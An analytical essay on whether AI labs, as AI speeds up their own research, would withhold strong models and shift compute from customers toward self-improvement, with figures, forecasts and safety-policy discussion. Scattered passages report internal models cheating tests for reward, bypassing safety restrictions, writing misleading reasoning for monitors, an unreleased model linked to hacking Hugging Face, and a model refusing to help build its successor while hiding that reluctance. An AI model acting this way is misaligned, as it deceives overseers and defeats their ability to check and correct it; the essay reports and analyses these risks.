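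Models already help to build their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Opus 4.8, for example, though this is a weak test of Salib's argument because the task was to make the other model more aligned. A lab in a race would also be unlikely to accept a refusal. If a model openly declined to work on its successor, the lab would treat this as a fault that slowed research and try to train the reluctance away. If the training changed only what the model said, the model would still be resistant, but the lab would no longer be warned of it.

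## Whether a decisive advantage is foreseeable

Models already help to build their successors, but that gives a lab a reason to hurry only if its leaders expect this help to make research much faster soon and expect the lab that gets there first to stay ahead. People often treat evidence that research will speed up as evidence that the leader will stay ahead, but every lab could speed up together without any of them gaining a lasting lead.

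### How much AI speeds up research today

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

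Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for giving AI so much of the credit. The public part of the case rests largely on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Outsiders can check the broad trend but have to rely on METR's assessment of its cause.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

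1. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the training uses that power. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so better methods must explain the difference. They would have to improve two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two count equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. That puts the speed-up of researchers at somewhere between four and nine times.
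3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first. After some months at the faster pace, each new discovery takes more work, so Cotra's guess for today is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The match is encouraging but proves little, since Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, also warns that such self-reports may be too optimistic.

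Outsiders can test public models themselves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate these models' time horizons for METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's tasks, which are largely software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

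Estimates of how fast AI time horizons double are more reliable than estimates of how long the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The real pace of progress can therefore change a lot even while the time horizon doubles at a steady rate.

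Most of this progress is on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures, and those three mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, which gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction for the next model is probably closer to designing an evaluation than to passing a coding test.

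*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the comparison uses estimates derived from index scores instead of direct tests. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of dependable research. The gap doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because people could still work much faster by giving AI many short tasks and checking the results.

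### What the training records add

OpenAI has published a measure that does not rely on these tests. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before the later training that turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. Here the unseen text was OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

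AI may have caused this break, but gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, part of the steep fall reflects delayed progress, and the pace should ease once OpenAI has caught up. There is less than a year of data after the break, which is too little to rule this out.

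Loss can also miss large differences in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI in December with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

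If better methods drive progress, AI that finds them can speed up a lab's progress before new data centres are built. But a rival can copy a method far more easily than a data centre, and the lab still needs chips to test which methods work.

### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

A lab could automate all of its research and still see progress settle at a higher but steady speed. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes this outcome from continued acceleration by breaking the feedback loop into three links.

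Better models have to supply more research labour. Davidson thinks METR's report shows that this link is much stronger than expected, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress produced a very large increase in labour. More labour then has to produce more research, even though the number of chips for experiments stays the same. A doubling at Anthropic is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Finally, more research has to produce better models. Davidson sees slightly encouraging evidence here, since some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress being easier than before.

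Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

Software progress might also slow because some methods help much only in very large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would eventually have no larger runs in which to benefit from such methods. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how labs probably measure their progress, but asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

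### Forecasts that answer different questions

Forecasters disagree by decades, though partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
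| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |

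Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their several methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but METR's report on Anthropic influenced them more than any other evidence. They infer from it that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their forecast could move back, since it changed this much because of one heavily redacted report about one company.

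Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave the one-in-three figure as a private citizen in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. The figure also assumes that nobody slows down. Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave their figures in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps making AI research more efficient, by many orders of magnitude, with a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that this will happen.

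The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before METR's report and most of the year's breakthroughs. It asked when the event would happen, assuming it happens this century. The superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median of 2047. The event covers every desk job from law to accounting, and AI could transform a lab's own research long before it met that standard, so 2050 is not the panel's date for self-improvement.

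A lab can decide before the forecasters agree. In the earlier invented example, an extra month of alignment work was no longer worthwhile once a lab put the chance of a race for the prize above about 27 percent. A lab that used the forecasts for 2029 as that chance would take the month if it agreed with Erdil and skip it if it agreed with Kokotajlo. According to Patel, though, Erdil and Kokotajlo don't regard their difference as huge.

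The early dates would also shorten the takeoff period. If AI cannot yet automate AI engineering but will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, the period will last less than about 13 months. In Gan's model, that is short enough for the labs to put almost all their compute into research.

### How a lead of months could grow

Suppose two labs follow the same path, but one started three months earlier. Let one unit be the progress either lab makes in a month without AI, and suppose each lab's pace doubles after every six units because its models become better researchers.

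| Months since the leader started | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 10.5 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 11.25 | 24 | 10.5 | 13.5 |

After about 11 months, the leader is ahead by more than a year of work at the old pace. Its models may be able to do things the follower's cannot, and customers may notice. But the follower still reaches every milestone exactly three months after the leader. If a chip shortage then held both labs at eight times the old pace, the gap would settle at 24 units, which the follower could cover in three months. If progress stopped, the follower would catch up three months later.

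So acceleration alone widens the capability gap, but the follower remains the same amount of time behind. To gain a lasting advantage, the leader must use those three months to do something its rival cannot undo, such as signing up most of the customers, buying the chips the follower was counting on, or, in the extreme case, using its AI to disable the follower's research. Three months could be enough for the decisive strategic advantage that some writers fear. In an ordinary market it would usually be too short, since customers can switch to the follower's model when it arrives.

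The leader might also lengthen its lead by keeping its best model to itself. The follower would then learn less from the leader's products, while the leader's researchers could still use the model. Gan's contest gives a fixed advantage for each month of lead, so it may understate the reward for being first if capability grows much faster late in the takeoff period than it does now.

### What helps rivals catch up

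The leading labs start close together. In November 2026 the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind the best closed ones. Public models are an imperfect guide, because labs also have stronger unreleased ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's progress had not accelerated apart from one jump, but that the internal models make this hard to maintain. The true gap between two labs could therefore be larger than the public one, and neither lab's customers or investors would know.

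A lag of some months is short in most industries, but it would matter more near self-improvement, as the example shows. Even so, an open-weight model released a few months after the leader's could give every smaller lab a capable AI researcher, and with it some of the leader's acceleration.

Copying is the most serious threat to a lead that rests on better methods. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki also acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer idea of where the company stands. Labs probably wouldn't worry about this unless they thought rivals could use what they learned. Researchers who change employers also take much of this knowledge with them, including which approaches failed, and contracts protect it less well than they protect documents.

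Theft could end a lead suddenly. Christiano argues that labs should pause work on better algorithms until they can secure both their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, Christiano says, China could steal the superintelligence partway through the intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues think China would probably be able to steal the training recipe for an AI that surpassed human researchers, and maybe the weights too. A lab that believed this would have less reason to take risks to be first, because it might soon lose its lead. It might also decide that it could no longer risk slowing down once a thief had the same system.

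A shortage of chips limits how fast the leader can go, but it limits a poorer rival more. A follower that steals the leader's methods still needs the hardware to use them, and methods that help only in very large runs are of little use to a lab that can't afford one. But this advantage belongs to the lab with the most chips, which may not be the lab that first automates its research.

Governments are the least predictable obstacle. A state that believed a company was about to build something capable of overthrowing it would have strong reason to inspect the project, take it over or stop it. Mowshowitz already endorses a modest step in this direction, the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, including the full version of METR's report. The larger the advantage, the less likely a government is to let a private company keep it. But a government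 might also prolong the company's lead by protecting it from foreign rivals or giving it chips and contracts.

On present evidence, a lab can reasonably expect much faster research within a few years. A lead that no rival could overcome is harder to foresee, because it depends on what the leader could do in a few months and how well it could keep secrets. The chance of such a lead can affect a lab's decisions even if the lab isn't sure of getting it. But a lab that gives a lasting lead a 10 percent chance should value it at a tenth of what it would be worth if certain, and that discount may be enough for customers' wishes to remain the main influence on the lab's decisions.

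### What investors appear to expect

Investors could push labs to pursue a decisive advantage even if the labs' leaders were doubtful. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that self-improvement might be near. Cotra reports that, according to its prospectus, the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra judges from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it.

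Investors bought the shares anyway, in record amounts, but we can't tell why from the purchases alone. A fund that expected only fast-growing sales of coding models might have paid the same price as one that expected Anthropic to win a race to superintelligence.

Investment in labs with no sales should be a cleaner test of whether investors expect a decisive advantage, because current customers can't explain it. Safe Superintelligence has raised money without selling a product, and some of its investors may be betting on such an advantage. But investors also fund drug companies years before those companies have anything to sell, and a lab's backers may hope to sell their stake at a profit or have a larger company pay to hire its researchers.

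The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 fits ordinary commercial valuation better than it fits the expectation of a prize to be won soon. Investors were worried about how companies would finance their spending and whether it would earn enough. Those worries matter most when profits are distant. If they lead investors to demand a return of 12 percent a year instead of 10, a payment due in ten years loses about 16 percent of its present value, but a payment due in one year loses only about 2 percent. If the market had been counting on a prize that somebody would win in 2027, a higher required return should have lowered share prices much less.

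METR's assessment, published in early November, and OpenAI's loss record, published later that month, both made rapid self-improvement look more likely. If the prize had dominated share prices, one might have expected this news to raise them, at least for the companies best placed to win. In a contest for a single prize, bad news for one lab should also be good news for its rivals, but the worries about financing and returns applied to the whole industry.

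This inference has limits. Most listed AI companies sell chips, cloud services or software, and wouldn't hold the prize if a lab won it. Financing also matters in a race, since a lab that can't pay for its chips will probably lose. And some investors may have sold because they feared a catastrophe or a government crackdown. The fall therefore suggests that expectations of ordinary profit set most of the price, but the price could also include a small allowance for a final prize.

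Interest rates can reveal whether investors expect transformative AI, even when share prices can't. The prospect of worthless money doesn't affect how Miller's investor chooses between shares and bonds, but it gives that investor less reason to save. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, would rather spend now, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest after inflation. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this test in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) and concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 years. That was before most of the progress described here. The test has also become harder to interpret, because heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if nobody expects an intelligence explosion.

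Investors may know too little to price in a decisive advantage. The evidence that METR found most persuasive is visible to Anthropic's leaders but not to its shareholders, and Mowshowitz notes that people inside the labs had been warning of rapid acceleration before outsiders took it seriously. A lab could therefore direct its research towards an advantage that its share price barely reflects. Its shareholders would still affect how fast it moved, because they help pay for the chips, but they would be rewarding sales growth and might never ask which lab would gain the advantage.

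## How labs use their strongest models and their computing power

A lab shifting its focus from customers to self-improvement would probably keep its strongest models for itself and move computing power from serving customers to research. It might also tolerate faults in its research models that it wouldn't accept in a product. Outsiders have some evidence about withheld models and how labs divide their computing power, but very little about the standards labs set for models they use internally.

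### Models that stay inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The Axios report is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. The companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

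The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small minority, so the article is a poor guide to the balance of opinion inside either lab. There is better evidence that the labs have stronger models than the ones they release. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Mills also attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a model can evidently affect the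 world outside the lab before it is released.

It is harder to say how many months separate the internal models from the public ones. OpenAI published a chart showing that its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that the sharp rise in late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had the model several weeks before customers did, an ordinary head start for a company testing its own product.

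The gap between the models labs use internally and the ones they release may grow. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for a 2026 paper, and 17 of them expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve advanced coding and AI research systems for their own use, according to the newsletter article *AI Isn't Just Improving*. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives several reasons to expect this. When progress speeds up, the same delay of a few months leaves customers with a model further behind. Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't help research. The lab has to build filters against misuse, arrange secure access through cloud companies and deal with lawyers. It also has to train the model for tasks like designing slides, which a model that only helps with AI research may never need to do.

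Patel adds that a lab might also have a political reason to use a model only privately, which is to avoid the public or government backlash it might expect if each new release threatened another group of office workers. This is a prediction about the next year or two, since Patel notes that the data do not yet show AI automating whole white-collar jobs.

### Why a lab might hold a model back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it feared that the model's hacking ability would be misused, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic would have had little reason to release such a similar model so soon if it had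 mainly wanted to keep a research tool from its rivals. But its own researchers could have benefited from the delay even if that was not the purpose.

The cost of serving a model could also keep it off the market. *AI*, a newsletter essay (Parekh, 2026), describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) in about 36 hours. At the highest current public price of $40 per million output tokens, the run would cost about $1,250. A customer who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in the same time. The model was unreleased, so nobody outside Anthropic knows what it cost to run, but at the $125 per million charged for Mythos Preview, the bill would be about $3,900.

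A lab couldn't offer that much use of such a model for $200 a month, but it could still sell the model by the token to businesses willing to pay, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Cost therefore explains rationing a model better than it explains refusing to sell it at all. When chips are scarce, though, serving customers also takes up chips that the lab could have used for research, and a lab in a race will value that research highly.

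Patel's main explanation is that the leading lab will earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of what it has now. Neither company gives this as its reason for withholding models. The employees who spoke to Mills feared instead that executives would choose profits over safety and release models that ought to stay internal. If they are right about the pressure on their executives, sales still strongly influenced the labs in November 2026.

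OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. Both replies are consistent with caution, but a lab that wanted to keep its best research tools private could say the same. The motives would be easier to distinguish if a lab had finished its safeguards and had plenty of chips but still declined to release a model.

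### When a withheld model helps to build its successor

A lab's reason for withholding a model determines whether it makes sense to use it internally. If the lab fears that strangers will use the model to make weapons, limiting access to a small group of vetted employees is much safer. But if the lab fears that it can't control the model, the problem remains no matter who gives the instructions.

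Much of what Mills reports is of this second, more troubling kind. Reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully", which would defeat many existing safety methods.

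Suppose the lab with the faulty coding model finds that the next version invents test results more often and disguises them better, and decides it is unfit for sale. If the lab had sold it, thousands of firms would have tried it on their own software, and some would have traced a failure to an invented result and complained. If the lab instead uses the model to run experiments on its successor, it gets no such complaints and has no sales to lose by ignoring them. Its own engineers will still look for faults, but mainly for those that slow their research.

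Labs do use their models for research and development, at least in general. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised it. Earlier that year, Anthropic had said that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021–2025 average, though code volume is a poor measure of research.

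These figures don't measure how much of the work went to models that Anthropic had judged unfit to release. There is good evidence that labs withhold strong models and that they use models to build better ones, but there is no documented case of a lab deciding not to sell a model because it couldn't control it, then using that model for capability research. Anthropic does accept, in its reply to Mills, that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

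### Ninety days of public use

To bring customers back into the process, Patel proposes that no lab be allowed to use a model to help build its successor until the model has been available to the public for at least 90 days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislators to consider a waiting period, and Patel's proposal builds on this by requiring that the public have access to the model while the lab waits.

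Patel argues that using a model to build a stronger one is far more dangerous than selling it, so a model that isn't safe enough to sell isn't safe enough for self-improvement either. Under the rule, a lab could still take as long as it needed to prepare safeguards before release. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own work while American labs waited. Patel also expects the rule to alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and to make it harder for one company to gather power in secret.

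One objection is that public use and internal use call for different kinds of safety. A public model has to withstand determined strangers who try prompt after prompt to get help making a weapon, while a research model mostly works for employees. Patel replies that a lab has to solve the problems of public release anyway before it can trust a model to work on its successor. If the lab's monitors can't spot a user getting help with a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to spot a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data.

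That reply is convincing about monitors but less so about resistance to hostile prompts, which an internal model needs much less. The rule could also backfire by making public release a condition of staying in the race. A lab in a hurry would then have a new reason to release a dangerous model early, and much of the resulting harm would fall on people outside the lab.

AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found the essay convincing overall but was less persuaded that 90 days of trouble-free release would be strong evidence that a model was safe for self-improvement. Few customers ask a model to design new training methods, and if the released version refused all advanced AI research, none of them could test it on the work that matters most. A longer period of observation may also reveal little if a model behaves well whenever it suspects people are watching.

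The lab might also use a different version internally. Patel would allow Anthropic to use Mythos for research once Fable was public. Customers would then be testing the model with its public safeguards, while researchers might be using it without some of them.

The rule would set a lab back by less than 90 days for each new model, because the lab could keep using the previous one. If the new model would double the speed of research, three months of work with the old model would take a month and a half with the new one, so the lab would lose a month and a half. If the new model would speed up research by a fifth, the lab would lose half a month. In general, a lab that waits *w* months loses *w*(1 − 1/*s*) months, where *s* is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. Labs would therefore lose the most time, and be most tempted to evade the rule, when each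 model greatly speeds up work on the next.

No lab is likely to accept that loss alone, and Patel wants the rule to bind the whole industry and expects it to ease the race. The evidence from race models is less clear, since in simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors who learn that they are close may take fewer precautions.

The rule could restore customers' influence only if they were able to make real use of the model. A lab that no longer needed their money could offer it at an absurdly high price, wait 90 days and carry on. Legislators would have to define public release in a way that ruled this out.

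### How much computing power goes to research

The best figures on compute concern Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it could list its shares. It spent $8.945bn on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286bn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Gan read the accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than paying customers.

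If that percentage applies to the whole $8.945bn, Anthropic spent at most about $2.4bn on serving paying customers, who paid nearly seven times that amount. On average, then, chips that serve customers bring in several times what they cost, yet Anthropic used most of its chips for other things. This is further evidence that it values research above immediate sales, though some of that research goes into the models it will sell next.

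In a passage quoted by AdamYedidia, Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness as saying that more than 70 percent of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. This is similar to Gan's estimate, but both may derive from the same accounts, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. They also count different things, since Gan's figure includes the cost of serving free users, who could be considered customers. Neither figure separates capability research from safety research.

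A lab's research share would have to be rising, not just large, to show that the lab is turning away from customers. Only one of the available figures describes a change. According to the letter, Anthropic's internal use is roughly a third of all Claude use in the world, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. For every 100 units of customer use, internal use would have risen from at most 11 units to about 50, at least a four-and-a-half-fold increase within a few months. Customers may still have used Claude more than before, and some of the internal use was presumably routine office work.

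Patel concludes that the leading labs are really self-improvement companies that serve users along the way and will one day no longer need them. Anthropic's finances suggest that this day is some way off. Mowshowitz calculates that the company took in $3.9bn more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so its customers were already helping to pay for its research. But its revenue for those six months was only about 2 percent of the roughly $800bn it has committed to spend on computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time, while the commitments remain. A lab in this position can give research the larger share of its chips, but it still needs to keep its customers.

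### Disclosing and auditing the split

Labs don't regularly publish how they use their chips, so outsiders have to estimate it from accounts and leaks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for labs to publish this information, so that others could verify a slowdown in which labs move compute from capability research to customers.

1. The lab logs every piece of work its chips do, in chip-hours. Each entry records who started the work, when it ran and on what kind of chip. For research, the log includes the code and data. For a model answering requests, it includes which model ran and whether the output later fed into training. If an AI agent starts an experiment, the log links the two.

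2. The lab converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the work into capability research and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The lab also estimates how much of its compute stood idle.

3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and likely errors. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it placed outside capability research, where larger projects are more likely to appear.

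4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In one of their examples, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research and 19 percent to customers. Another 2 percent serves customers but also produces training data, so capabilities get 66 percent in total. Safeguards against misuse and other research take 4 percent each, and 7 percent is idle. In a second example, a lab that has slowed down uses 20 percent for capability research and 51 percent for customers. These numbers illustrate the method and are not measurements of any lab, although 66 percent is not far from the estimates for Anthropic.

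Without the broad definition in the second step, a lab could label an experiment "safety" because it had some safety benefit, and so move much of its ordinary research into that category. The random sample makes such relabelling risky. If a tenth of the compute outside capability research were mislabelled, a sample of 30 projects would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the project's description.

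Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when labs would have much more reason to cheat. Executives might lie, or staff might run capability research on outside computers. The figures could also drift without anyone lying, if staff keep classifying borderline work in the lab's favor. The proposal therefore calls for labs to publish the figures where false reports carry penalties, starting with the safety framework they publish under California's SB 53 and moving later to financial disclosures. A chief executive legally responsible for the figures would have good reason to check them.

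Dean and Larsen think the error could be about 6 percent with extra auditing measures, even when labs are trying hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a lab that reported 20 percent for capability research might be using 26 percent, which is still easy to distinguish from 66 percent. Stricter limits would be harder to enforce. In Gan's model, a common rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would limit capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, and an error of 6 points would let a lab use nearly twice that.

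### What outsiders know about internal standards

A complete record of how a lab used its chips would show how fast it was trying to move, but not how carefully it had tested the models doing the work. Journalists have had little to report about this. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented an October 2026 report on how the labs were pursuing self-improvement as a rare look at the subject.

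Anthropic published some of its reasoning in a February 2026 report on the risks of its models, which included a section on automated research. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

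METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with the company, but readers without that access could not have checked much of the case. Weak published evidence doesn't prove that Anthropic's internal standards were low, and a lab that published nothing would have avoided this criticism.

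Internal standards could also differ from public ones without being lower. A lab might remove a model's refusals for its own security researchers but add safeguards that its public product lacks, such as recording everything the model does and keeping it off the internet. To show that the internal standard was lower, one would need to know which faults the lab had found, which of them would have kept the model from being sold, and what the lab then used the model for.

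Dean and Larsen's log would record which model each internal request went to and which research jobs followed from it. An auditor with a list of the models a lab had declined to release could then check whether any of them had been used to develop a successor. The auditor would still have to ask the lab why it had declined to release them.

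## What labs have promised, and what they did as rivals drew close

Outsiders can read labs' published promises to slow down or stop, but they can't see which standards a lab applies to its internal models. Anthropic issued the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to the announcement of Anthropic's latest rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). If competition makes labs less cautious as self-improvement gets closer, later versions of these policies should make more allowance for rivals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's do, though this is evidence from only two companies.

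### OpenAI's allowance for careless rivals

OpenAI once said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but it replaced that rule in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and self-improvement. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards while it is still in development.

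The new framework also covers the case in which a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

1. It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

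OpenAI justifies the provision by arguing that a careless rival raises the danger to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own precautions can achieve. Critics objected at once, and Fortune quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful competitor. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, with OpenAI and one rival at 8 and another rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the lab at 3, and only the first condition would prevent it from doing so.

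That condition should be much harder to meet for self-improvement than for weapons. If a rival's model will help a terrorist make a pathogen, the terrorist does not need OpenAI's model, so OpenAI's refusal to help achieves less. But a rival's uncontrolled research model does not make OpenAI's any safer, so a lab that lowered its safeguards in response would add to the total risk.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard. OpenAI also writes that standard, and its chief executive makes the final decision, which the internal safety advisory group cannot block.

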